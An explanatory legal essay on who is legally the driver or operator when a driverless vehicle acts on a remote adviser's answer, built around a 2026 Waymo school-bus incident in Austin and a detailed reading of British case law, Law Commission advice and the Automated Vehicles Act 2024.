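# Who legally counts as the operator when an AI acts on a remote human's advice

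## Remote advisers and what it means to be the operator

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is switched on. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks on these systems have people in offices, sometimes in another state or country, who respond when a vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve alone. These people are remote advisers, meaning they guide an automated system, or a human decision-maker on the spot, without controlling the action. If a vehicle acts on wrong advice, the party responsible for the result could be the adviser, the company that runs the system, the vehicle's owner or, under some statutes, the system itself. Legislatures have worked on this question mainly for vehicles, but it also arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or buying things, because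 many of them stop to consult a person.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, began investigating robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, that had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Investigators reconstructed one incident from video in the preliminary report on investigation HWY26FH007, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

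At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, in daylight and clear weather, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing those signals and to stay stopped. A Waymo Jaguar with nobody on board, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Jaguar sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Jaguar drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed it, and there was no crash.

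The sequence of events suggests that the car proceeded because of the remote adviser's wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the industry's remote staff from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the car as having relied on that answer. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the NTSB, whose preliminary report leaves the probable cause undetermined.

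That caution matters because Waymo had already admitted to a software fault that looked much the same from the street. In a recall notice filed in December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the lights went off or the arm folded (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo also stated that every affected car already had the corrected software, so the Jaguar had presumably received the fix well before January 12. NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations came after Waymo had declared the remedy complete. The NTSB describes a remote answer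 only in the January 12 incident, so bad advice may explain that incident but none of the others.

### Driving, choosing a path, answering a question, watching

The Michigan agent answered a question and never told the car to go. The question was ambiguous, because "No" could mean that the vehicle ahead was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Remote workers do quite different things for automated vehicles, and who is driving depends on what they do.

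The clearest case is remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates it. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies much of the industry's vocabulary, treats that person as the driver, with authority to overrule the automated system. Its example is a delivery vehicle that breaks down on a campus, parks itself at the roadside, and is then driven home by someone using a wireless link. Commercial services mostly avoid remote driving. When Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, replied that its design does not allow it. Tesla replied that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph.

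Waymo's letter describes a form of remote assistance that comes about as close to driving as assistance can. A specially trained agent could use a company tool to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road onto the shoulder, at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. Waymo does not class this as remote driving and wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. Still, the agent decides when the car moves and roughly where it ends up.

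More often the remote person approves or chooses a path. This is a form of remote assistance, in which a person outside the vehicle gives the driving system information, approval or a suggestion and the system keeps driving. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) illustrates the boundary with a passing manoeuvre. A remote person who performs the pass is driving, while one who sends instructions for the vehicle to carry out by itself is assisting. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes one method where the person sets points for the vehicle to pass through and another where the person picks from several paths the system proposes. Motional, another of the seven companies, gave the example of a car stuck in a congested pick-up area. The car stops and proposes a plan, and the agent either approves it or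 suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row. The system then checks the road again when it is time to move and stays put if something is in the way. The NTSB recorded that a remote agent gave a Waymo car directions to the curb after the car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, on January 23.

Sometimes the system needs only a fact. SAE International's standard also has an example of this, in which a vehicle stops for an object that looks too big to drive over and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag. That assistant also tells the vehicle to proceed, whereas the agent in the Austin case supplied only the identification, and the software decided to move based on it. Under the standard's definitions, the system was driving throughout. The standard does not even count it as remote driving when a police officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers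 should ignore a particular stop sign, which is a far plainer instruction than the Michigan agent gave.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its system decides whether to use or reject what an agent sends. The other companies gave Markey similar assurances, and his office replied that the Austin incident casts doubt on them. That doubt is stronger when an agent supplies a fact than when an agent suggests a path. A car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors show, and Waymo points to a video in which one of its cars delays a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. A car that sends a query about a bus's signals has usually failed to resolve exactly that point, so it has little to check the reply against. Waymo would answer that its system sometimes sends a request when it could confidently proceed anyway, and that the system settles the vast majority of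 requests before any agent replies. On East Oltorf Street, though, the car had stopped correctly and moved off after a human gave it false information.

The remaining role is remote monitoring, in which a person watches but leaves the driving to the system. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of remote-control methods at road works, uses a ranking in which this role involves the least interaction, because information flows only from the vehicle to the person. The robotaxi company Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but do not get involved until the system requests help, while Waymo wrote that its agents do not monitor vehicles at all.

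The Law Commission (2023), which recommends law reform for England and Wales, counts as a driver anyone who monitors a vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". BSI (2023), the British standards body, adapted its definition of remote driving from that one. On this view, a person can be driving without touching the controls, and the role with the least interaction can carry the heaviest duty. Unlike an adviser, this person has to notice the problem. SAE International's standard gives the example of a fire alarm: someone who reacts when it rings was not necessarily monitoring it. The Michigan agent was similarly waiting for an alert.

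### What the word "operator" has to settle

None of this decides who the operator is in law. SAE International's standard does not define "operator" and warns that terms such as "driver" and "operator" may have legal meanings that differ from their technical ones. Nuro, which licenses its driving system to other companies, told Markey that the system is "the only driver and operator of the vehicle". Nuro may have been right about what moves the car, but that does not settle who should receive a traffic ticket.

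In ordinary driving, one person fills every role. Each of the other five vehicles that passed the bus presumably had a driver, who committed the offence, needed a licence, could lose it, and would have been the first person to face a claim if a child had been hurt. When no one is in the driver's seat, who committed the offence, who needs a licence, and who would face a claim are separate questions that can have different answers.

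Austin's school buses carry cameras, and when the school district's police find a violation, they mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The station listed January 12 among the Waymo violations. Waymo owns its cars, so the citations went to the company, and nobody had to decide whether the agent, the software or the company had been driving. The police had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, and about 98 percent of the recipients in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo had 24 violations. The comparison is rough because a fleet on many streets every morning has far more chances to offend than one commuter. But a ticket works by changing a driver's behaviour, and these went to a company that must find and correct a fault in its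 software or in the way it uses remote staff.

Permission to drive and punishment by a regulator are also separate questions. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) cites Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who explained that federal law sets safety standards for vehicles, while state legislatures are responsible for dealing with the computerized "drivers". The federal regulator therefore pursues Waymo over a product defect. A state can act against a company's permission to be on the road, as California did in 2023 when it suspended the permits of Cruise, another robotaxi company. The NTSB knows the most about the Austin incident but has no power to punish anyone.

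The last question is who pays for harm. It did not arise on January 12, because nobody was hurt. It could arise from the collision in Santa Monica, where the child had minor injuries. The party who pays need not be the one named on any ticket or permit.

Most of these questions lead back to one company in Waymo's case, because Waymo owns the cars, answers for them as manufacturer in the recall, runs them on the road and supervises the remote staff, although in Austin it offers rides through a partnership with Uber. Nuro wants to put its system into privately owned cars. If a remote adviser sent the same wrong "No" to one of those cars, the adviser could work for Nuro, another company could have built the car, and the registered owner could be a private person at home. If citations went to the registered owner, they would then reach the person least able to prevent the next violation.

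### How the law picks someone

The most familiar method is for a court to ask who controlled the act, meaning who steered, braked, or made the decisive choice. This works well for remote driving but badly for the Austin agent, who gave the car a reason to move without moving it. If the court concludes that the software was in control, the operator is something that cannot pay a fine or lose a livelihood.

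A legislature can avoid the need to determine who actually operated the car by adopting a deeming rule, which names a person, company or system and treats it as the operator, whatever it did in fact. A prosecutor then need only prove the violation and that the defendant fits the statute's description. Being deemed the operator does not imply wrongdoing, and the rule usually applies only for a stated purpose, so the deemed operator under the traffic code may not be the one who owes compensation. Whether the rule is fair depends largely on whom the legislature names. Naming whoever can repair the system makes much more sense than naming someone who merely holds the title to the car. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026) argues that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. This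 offers some support for naming the company, since only the company that designs the combination can answer for its safety.

Courts deciding who must pay for an injury commonly ask who failed to take reasonable care. They ask this after the event, generally only when there has been actual harm, and they can find several people at fault. Had the Jaguar hit a student, a lawyer could have blamed the agent for misreading the scene, the company for combining two questions into one and accepting a one-word answer, or the designers for letting that answer outweigh whatever had made the car stop. Much would have depended on what the agent could see on the screen in Novi.

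Under a licensing system, the legislature forbids an activity to anyone without permission and attaches conditions to that permission. A regulator can withdraw it when the holder breaks the conditions, even if nobody has been hurt. With remote work, it is hard to decide whose licence counts, because the car was in Texas and the adviser in Michigan, and about half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines. Medicine has long had a similar problem when a specialist in one state advises a doctor who is treating a patient in another, and the treating doctor decides what to do. US states generally require a doctor to hold a licence where the patient is, but many have a consultation exception, which lets a doctor without a local licence advise a doctor who has one.

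## When remote help counts as driving in British law

Most British traffic offences apply to whoever is driving, but the Road Traffic Acts do not define "drive". Courts have defined it case by case, often on unusual facts. None of the leading cases involved a wireless link, but a prosecutor would still have to meet the test they set in a case against someone in a remote operations centre.

### What the courts call driving

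The usual starting point is *Regina v MacDonagh*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1974. The defendant, who was disqualified from driving, stood in the road and pushed a car along with his shoulder against the door pillar and one hand on the steering wheel. The court allowed his appeal against conviction. Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice, held that the essence of driving is using the driver's controls to direct the vehicle's movement, whatever produces that movement. He adopted a condition from a Scottish case, *Ames v MacLeod*, that a driver must be "in a substantial sense controlling the movement and direction of the car". He added that the activity must also be driving in the ordinary sense of the word, which pushing a car is not. Otherwise people might need a licence and insurance in situations Parliament never had in mind.

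This test does not require the driver to be inside the vehicle. In *Ames v MacLeod*, a man walked beside a car that had run out of petrol, steering it down a slight slope with one hand, and the Scottish court found that he was driving. A person does not have to do much to be driving, either. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), its advice to government, describes a drunk man who sat in the driving seat, released the parking brake and let the car roll 30 feet. The court convicted him even though the steering was locked and the keys were not in the ignition. In 2018 a man set his car's driver assistance system to 40 mph on a motorway and moved to the passenger seat. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving.

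A car can have two drivers at once. The trade magazine Commercial Motor describes two cases from the 1950s. In one, an instructor kept one hand on the steering wheel and the other on the handbrake while a learner worked the pedals, and the court held that both were driving. In the other, a father sat beside his 15-year-old son and could reach every control, but he was not driving, because he had not used any of them. By analogy, being able to take over a car does not by itself make a remote worker its driver.

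The newest case, the Court of Appeal's *R v OFM* (2026), goes further than the older ones in how little control a driver may need. A man standing beside a car leaned in and turned the key to warm it up. The car was in gear with the handbrake not fully on, and it shot forward and hit a stroller, killing a six-month-old child. The trial judge ruled that the man could not have been driving, since he touched no other control and could hardly have stopped the car. The Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the question back for a jury. It reasoned that the ignition is one of the principal controls and that the man had meant to start the engine, even though he had not meant the car to move. His inability to stop the car did not decide the question, because otherwise careless drivers would no longer be drivers once they lost control. Intention still matters, and the court distinguished an earlier case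 in which a man who accidentally pressed the accelerator while struggling with the car's owner was not driving.

The disputes in these cases all concerned someone who handled the car. By contrast, the Law Commission treats it as well established that a driving instructor who only gives advice is not driving, and neither is a banksman, the marshal who directs a reversing lorry. It is harder to say whether the same holds when the guidance goes to a machine.

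### The Law Commission's definition

The government asked the Law Commission in 2022 to clarify the legal status of remote driving. After a consultation that drew 41 responses, the Commission defined a driver as an individual who does any one of the following:

- steers;
- brakes, releases a brake or accelerates;
- monitors the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention in the way it drives.

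The driver has to be human. The Commission accepted that an automated driving system can do the whole driving task, but the law on drivers is written for someone who has an age, can give a breath sample and can go to prison. A person who does only part of the task takes on all of a driver's duties, including insurance, roadworthiness and children's seat belts. The Commission reasoned that if such a person did not count as a driver, a vehicle could be on the road with neither a complete automated system nor anyone legally responsible for driving it.

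The advice is aimed at people who cannot see the road directly. Ordinary driving law works well enough for someone who parks a car by phone from a few metres away, or who steers the rear wheels of a lorry carrying a wind turbine, an example from the Law Commission's summary. A "beyond line-of-sight" driver is outside the vehicle and relies on something other than spectacles to see some safety-critical part of the scene. Such a driver can still be quite close to the vehicle. One developer proposed a trial in which a safety driver would follow an automated vehicle in another car and use cameras to see the road ahead of the automated vehicle, and the Commission thought this would be beyond line-of-sight.

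A remote assistant, in the Commission's terms, does not become a driver by advising an authorised vehicle on a manoeuvre, provided they are not also watching it in readiness to step in at once. The Law Commission (2022) had earlier framed the exception in terms of direct control over steering and speed. Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, pointed out a gap, using the example of a worker who has no driving controls but must flag any obstacle that the sensors miss. The vehicle would not be self-driving, because it would need that worker, but the worker would not be a driver under the earlier definition. The Commission therefore widened the monitoring category to cover any input that makes the vehicle change speed or direction, even if the input is not steering or braking.

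A driver can be charged with offences ranging from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving. A negligent assistant can commit far fewer offences, though these include gross negligence manslaughter in very serious cases. The Commission thought the distinction between drivers and assistants should not affect licensing or compensation, and tried to keep it out of both.

### Drawing a path, approving a manoeuvre, pressing stop

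The Commission, following SAE International, accepts that a remote person who gives a vehicle a new route around roadworks is assisting rather than driving, provided the vehicle takes the input into account and then makes its own decision about a safe path. The Academy of Robotics, a company that responded to the consultation, said that a remotely driven vehicle always carries out the trajectory it receives, while advice is one probable option for the software to process.

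Oxbotica objected that modern human drivers also send requests to electronics. Anti-lock brakes alter the braking the driver applies, and automatic emergency braking can stop a car that its driver is steering at a wall. The objection is good because the person steering at the wall is still the driver, so a vehicle's ability to override a dangerous command cannot be what makes the command advice. For the distinction between commands and advice to hold, the vehicle must also work out for itself whether and how to follow the path. The Commission conceded that the line can blur and called it a matter of fact and degree for a court.

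Approving a manoeuvre is easier to classify when the system has proposed it. The Commission cites a 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, under which a "remote intervention operator" may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill. The operator may also ask a vehicle that has made an emergency stop to move itself to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. Under the regulation, the system is still driving in both situations. Some developers told the Commission that simply releasing the brakes was not driving either, but the Commission disagreed, as the case of the drunk man would suggest. The difference, which an onlooker could not see, is whether the system had its own plan and checked it before moving. Waymo's tool for prompting a stopped car onto the shoulder is harder to classify than the EU example, because the steering angles are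 fixed in advance and the system has little to plan.

The sharpest disagreement on the facts was over the emergency stop. TRL, a transport research organisation, observed that advising a vehicle to make a safe stop would look very similar to braking if the safe stop were just an emergency stop function. Braking is driving under the Commission's definition, but under the EU regulation a remote person may request such a manoeuvre without driving. The better guide is probably what the person was doing beforehand. Someone who watches the road in order to press a stop button is already driving, and the Commission warned that failing to press it could amount to careless or dangerous driving. Someone who is handling a passenger's call and asks the car to pull over has a much better claim to be assisting.

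### Control in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), which Parliament passed fifteen months after the advice, uses a similar idea of control for a different purpose. Section 1 sets the self-driving test, which a vehicle must satisfy before the Secretary of State can authorise it. The vehicle must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its equipment, rather than an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

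Under section 1(6), control means control of the vehicle's motion. Someone who tells a car what an object is, or where its passenger wants to go, influences its motion without controlling it in any obvious sense. Under section 44(1), "equipment" includes electronics outside the vehicle, so a car can still be autonomous when some of its software runs on a distant server. But if that software merely relays a worker's steering commands, an individual would be in control and the car would not be autonomous. The monitoring condition is slightly wider than the Commission's, because it lacks the words "safety-critical". Read literally, it means a car is not autonomous if a person watches it in order to step in immediately, even just to stop it blocking a junction.

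These definitions determine whether a vehicle can be authorised. Section 1 applies only to Part 1 of the Act, which deals with regulation, so it does not settle whether a person was driving when an offence took place. To decide a remote worker's own criminal liability, a court would still have to apply *MacDonagh*.

The Act protects one kind of human standby, the user-in-charge. Section 46 defines this as an individual who is in an authorised vehicle with a suitable self-driving feature switched on, and who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. Section 47 gives that person immunity from offences arising from the way the vehicle is driven, including its use of lights and signals. The immunity can continue after they take control if the offence results from something the vehicle did earlier and their own driving has been careful and competent.

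Section 48 removes the immunity in several situations, mainly when the vehicle has properly issued a demand for the person to take over and the time to do so has run out. It also removes the immunity for leaving the vehicle badly parked, for not paying tolls, and for deliberate interference to make the feature work where it is not authorised. For everything else, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver, so they must hold a licence and be sober, but it does not attribute to them anything the vehicle does by itself.

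A remote person cannot be the user-in-charge, because section 46 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the individual to be "in" the vehicle. Someone in a control room with a wheel, pedals and a live view may be just as ready to take over as someone in the driving seat, but does not have the user-in-charge's statutory immunity. They should not need it if they only advise. If they take control, they are driving and are as responsible as any other driver, even when the automated system put the car in a bad position seconds earlier.

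Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle when no individual is exercising control of it, or in a position to do so, unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed no-user-in-charge operator is overseeing the journey. Unlike section 46, it does not specify where the individual must be. On its wording, the offence would not apply to a hire car that someone drives from an office 50 miles away, because that person is exercising control.

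### What became of the advice on remote drivers

The Law Commission had wanted to deal with that hire car directly. It found that existing law neither banned remote driving nor clearly allowed it. A 1986 regulation requires a driver to have proper control and a full view of the road. Most respondents thought a screen could provide the view, but it was unclear what "proper control" meant for someone doing part of the task. Another regulation forbids leaving a vehicle unattended with its engine running. The Commission feared this uncertainty would deter careful companies and leave room for reckless ones.

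As a first step, the Law Commission proposed banning remote driving beyond line of sight unless a safety driver was in the vehicle. A company could obtain an exemption, called a Vehicle Special Order, by showing how its system would be safe. Ministers could introduce the ban without a new Act, but the maximum fine would be only £1,000 for most vehicles, so the Commission regarded it as temporary. In the longer term, it wanted a licensed organisation to be responsible for every remotely driven vehicle. A company with a self-driving fleet would include remote driving in its no-user-in-charge operator's licence, while a company that only drove vehicles remotely would need a separate licence as an "Entity for Remote Driving Operation".

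A remote driver would have a new defence if a competent and careful driver in the same circumstances would not have known of the problem, or would not have avoided the offence. Under current law, the remote driver is the person most exposed to prosecution, even though they may have no way to tell that the tyres are bald or that a sensor has failed. The Commission wanted that responsibility to move to the organisation.

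The Law Commission took a harder line on driving from abroad, proposing a ban until international agreements made enforcement possible, with powers for the police to seize vehicles. Developers had mentioned Estonia and Belarus as possible bases, partly because of lower costs. English courts could probably try an offence committed on English roads, but the police could not breathalyse a driver in another country before the driver sobered up, and inspectors could not walk into the control centre. The proposed offence covers driving, so a remote assistant in the same foreign office would fall outside it. This is awkward because several of the Commission's reasons, such as the difficulty of inspecting the centre and obtaining evidence, apply to both workers.

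The government has taken up part of this. The 2024 Act lets ministers license operators for journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is controlling it, provided the vehicle has an authorised no-user-in-charge feature. This leaves room for remote driving alongside self-driving. The Act contains no separate licence for remote driving companies, no defence for remote drivers and no ban on driving from abroad. On its *Remote driving* project page, the Law Commission still says it is for government to decide whether to accept its conclusions.

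The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, drew on the advice and sought views on when to permit remote driving. Its suggested uses were recovering a faulty vehicle at low speed, helping a vehicle past something it cannot handle, and routinely driving the short stretch between a depot and the motorway. The department took a firmer position on remote assistance, saying that the tasks should not be safety critical and that the automated system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

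Much of the framework is unfinished. The government's legislation website labels Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which contains the user-in-charge rules and the new offence, "prospective", meaning not in force. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and consultation on a draft ran until 9 September 2026, according to Wired-Gov's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reported plans for another consultation in the second half of 2026 and for regulations to be in place from the second half of 2027. But most of the permit scheme for automated taxis and buses came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

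### Was the Michigan agent driving?

Suppose the Austin incident had happened on a British road with the same rule about school buses. The Michigan agent did not steer, brake or accelerate, which counts strongly against driving under *MacDonagh*. In section 1(6)'s terms, the vehicle's equipment controlled its motion. The agent responded to a request and, as far as the NTSB's account shows, had not been watching the car in order to intervene. The Law Commission gives classifying an unidentified object as an example of remote assistance, which is close to what the agent did. On these authorities, the agent was advising the automated driving system, which was driving.

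The argument that the agent was driving rests on the effect of the answer. The car had stopped correctly and, as far as the sequence of events shows, the only open question was whether the bus's signals were active. If they were, the car had to stay. Once the agent had answered "No", the software only had to decide how to pull away. The Commission treats advice differently from control because the vehicle makes its own decision after receiving advice, but on this view the agent had already made the only decision that mattered. The answer then worked like releasing a brake, which is enough to make someone a driver even when the steering is locked. Being unable to stop the car afterwards would not help the agent, because the court in *R v OFM* rejected the idea that a driver must have effective control. The Commission has also accepted, in its monitoring category, that an input can count as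 intervention without being steering or braking.

A banksman who waves a lorry back into a cyclist is not driving, even though the lorry moved on his signal. The lorry driver has mirrors and a duty to use them, so the driver's own judgment comes between the signal and the movement. Waymo's remote agent looks like the banksman if the Jaguar checked the agent's answer against its own sensors before it went, but the comparison is much weaker if it did not. Whether it checked depends on Waymo's software, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

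The agent would still have a good defence that this was not "driving" in the ordinary meaning of the word. The man in *R v OFM* used a control of the car and meant to start its engine. The agent answered a question about a bus, and may not have known that one word would set the car moving. The case for control would be much stronger if the question had been whether the car could go. Treating the agent as the driver would also give them all of a driver's duties, including responsibility for the state of the tyres, for a vehicle they had dealt with through a screen. For these reasons, a British court would probably treat the agent as an adviser.

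The argument has more force against the car's authorisation. A regulator applying section 1 would not need to prove that any worker committed an offence. If remote answers regularly decide whether a fleet's cars pass a stopped bus, it could find that the cars do not travel autonomously, or cannot do so safely and legally. The Department for Transport's view that assistance should not be safety critical supports this, because the agent's answer became safety critical once the car relied on it, and the agent did not control how much the car relied on it.

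## Making a licensed organisation answerable in Britain

A court is unlikely to treat a remote worker who only advises a vehicle as its driver, and a vehicle that satisfies the self-driving test has no other driver to prosecute. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes organisations answerable instead. It creates two roles, and one company may hold both. The holder of either role must be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

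### The company behind the driving and the company behind the journey

The authorised self-driving entity answers for how the vehicle drives. Under section 6, every authorised vehicle must have one at all times, and section 10 requires a public register naming it. The entity has "general responsibility" for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test, so its duty lasts as long as the authorisation. It is likely to be the company that builds the vehicle or writes its driving software.

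The no-user-in-charge operator is responsible for the journey. Section 12 lets ministers license organisations to detect and respond to problems when nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The Department for Transport expects those problems to include maintenance, passengers in difficulty, trouble with the load, emergencies and the limitations of the driving system. An operator might track its vehicles, send out a support van, talk to the police, advise the driving system or, within limits, drive the vehicle remotely.

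Neither role depends on owning the vehicle. The department expects a fleet's operator will probably be responsible for all non-driving tasks. The owner of a private car might remain responsible for insurance and roadworthiness while the operator managed breakdowns. That owner would not be responsible for how the car drives itself, whereas in Austin registered owners receive the school bus citations.

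*Driverless trucks and vans*, by the law firm Weightmans, gives the example of a driverless delivery van with mud over a sensor and asks who should have made sure it was fit to set off. Under the Act's division of duties, the operator probably should have noticed the mud. But if the van kept driving when it could not see properly, the self-driving entity would have to explain why.

Remote advice is harder to assign to one body. A car sends a question to its remote staff when it has met a problem on the journey, and responding to that problem is the operator's job. Acting on the answer is driving, which is the self-driving entity's job. Section 44(4) allows for this overlap, since both bodies can be "responsible" for the same vehicle at the same time.

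The operator's duties continue if a remote person takes over the driving. Under section 12(2)(b), a journey in a vehicle with an authorised no-user-in-charge feature counts as a no-user-in-charge journey if, at any point, no individual in the vehicle is exercising control of it. If a lorry drives itself along the motorway and someone in an office then drives it to the depot, the whole trip is one no-user-in-charge journey. Read literally, the definition would also cover a journey driven remotely from start to finish, but the department proposes to regulate only remote driving that supports the self-driving feature.

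### Judging the vehicle as if someone had been in control

Section 44(2) applies traffic rules to a vehicle with no driver by using a hypothetical one. A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, while an authorised feature is engaged, it does something that, had an individual been in control, would have been an offence or made someone liable to a penalty charge. Section 44(3) adds the assumption that nobody can prove anything about the hypothetical driver's state of mind.

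Running a red light would be an infraction, because the offence does not depend on what the driver meant to do. An offence that requires proof of intention or knowledge would not count. The assumption probably also works against companies, since they could not argue that the imaginary driver honestly believed the light was green. This matters for remote advice because a human driver who acted on bad information might try to rely on an honest mistake, but the Act attributes no beliefs to the imaginary driver.

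A vehicle can commit an infraction under the Act only while the feature is engaged. If a remote driver switches the feature off and then runs a red light, the vehicle has committed no infraction, and the police would have to pursue the remote driver.

Industry has complained that the term is too broad. techUK's *Call for Evidence* (2026), a technology trade association's reply to the department, points out that traffic infractions vary widely in severity and asks which ones the government wants companies to find. The department's examples include a vehicle stopping on a pedestrian crossing and passengers under 14 not wearing seat belts. techUK also doubts that a vehicle can report its own infractions, because a system able to detect one would not have committed it. This objection is fair for a red light that the cameras missed, but weaker for remote advice, because the company can keep the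 question, the answer and the video, and its staff can check them afterwards.

### Notices, penalties and the "wholly caused" exception

Sections 34 to 36 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provide three kinds of notice:

- A compliance notice orders a company to take steps to prevent a repeat.
- A redress notice orders it to put right, or compensate for, the loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance that road users have suffered.
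- A monetary penalty notice orders it to pay the government.

Regulations will set the maximum penalty and may base it on turnover, including the turnover of connected companies. A subsidiary with little revenue could therefore face a penalty that reflects its parent's size. Redress notices do not replace ordinary claims for compensation, which follow separate rules.

A licensed operator or a self-driving entity can receive a notice for breaking a requirement that applies to it. The self-driving entity can also receive one if its vehicle commits an infraction, even without proof that the entity did anything wrong. The Act has no matching rule for operators, so an operator can receive a notice only for failing to meet its own requirements.

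The exception is an infraction "wholly caused" by a licensed operator's failure to comply with a requirement of its licensing regulations. The self-driving entity cannot be given any of the three notices for such an infraction. If the entity has met its own requirements, a wrong remote answer can have the following outcomes.

| What happened | Self-driving entity | No-user-in-charge operator |
|---|---|---|
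| The adviser was wrong, but the operator met every licensing requirement | Answers for the infraction | No ground for a notice |
| The operator broke a requirement, and that alone caused the infraction | No notice for the infraction | Answers for the breach |
| The operator broke a requirement, and the vehicle's design also contributed | Answers for the infraction | Answers for the breach |
| A remote person was driving with the feature switched off | No infraction to answer for | Answers only if it broke a requirement |

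The licensed organisation and the self-driving entity can both be responsible for the same wrong answer from a remote adviser. If the adviser makes a mistake but nobody has broken a rule, the self-driving entity is responsible. This seems a sensible default, because the entity can change how much weight the vehicle gives to a remote reply.

The exception does not protect the authorisation itself, because section 8 makes no allowance for an infraction that was entirely the operator's fault. After a single infraction, the Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation without the entity's agreement. The Secretary of State can also suspend it temporarily on suspicion alone, while investigating. A software company could therefore avoid a fine because its customer's remote staff were badly trained and still have its vehicles taken off the road.

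The department intends regulators to begin with advice, warnings and discussion, so they would not use these powers in every case. It contrasts this approach with the strict criminal enforcement that human drivers face. It expects to divide the work between the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency.

### What can be a crime

The main offences in the Act concern companies that stay outside the scheme or mislead the regulator. The Act does not make it a crime for a company's vehicle to commit an infraction.

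Section 53 covers the first kind. It applies to anyone who uses a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight, and to anyone who causes or permits someone else to do so, which could include a manager who sends out a fleet. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five if the vehicle causes serious injury and life if it causes death. People have a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the vehicle lacked a driver or licensed oversight.

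Under section 12(3), an operator "oversees" a journey if licensing requirements apply to the operator for that journey, even if it fails to meet them. A licensed operator whose staff ignored every call for help would therefore breach its licence but would not commit the section 53 offence. However, a company that kept its driverless vehicles running after a suspension would commit the offence, because section 9 provides that a suspended feature no longer counts as authorised for this purpose.

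Under section 24, a company that holds either role, or is applying for one, commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information when required. The prosecution does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years.

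For an operator, information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely vehicles are likely to complete the journeys the operator oversees. That could easily include how often the operator's remote advisers misread a scene. If the regulator asked for those figures and the operator left out the months with the most errors, it could commit the offence even if no vehicle had crashed.

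Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years if someone then dies or is seriously injured. The missing or false information must have concealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind must have caused the harm. If an operator concealed errors about stopped buses and one of its vehicles then hit a cyclist at a roundabout, the operator would not have committed this offence.

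A company cannot be jailed, so these prison sentences matter mainly for individuals. Regulations may require each company to nominate someone, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits the section 24 offence, section 26 makes the nominated person guilty of it too, unless they prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions. They cannot rely on the company's own defence. Section 27 extends the offence to senior managers who consented to or connived in it. The wording of section 25 suggests that anyone guilty in either of these ways could also be charged with the 14-year offence.

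A shift supervisor in the operations centre would rarely count as a senior manager, because section 27 requires a significant role in deciding how the company manages its activities. None of these provisions would make the adviser liable for the wrong answer itself.

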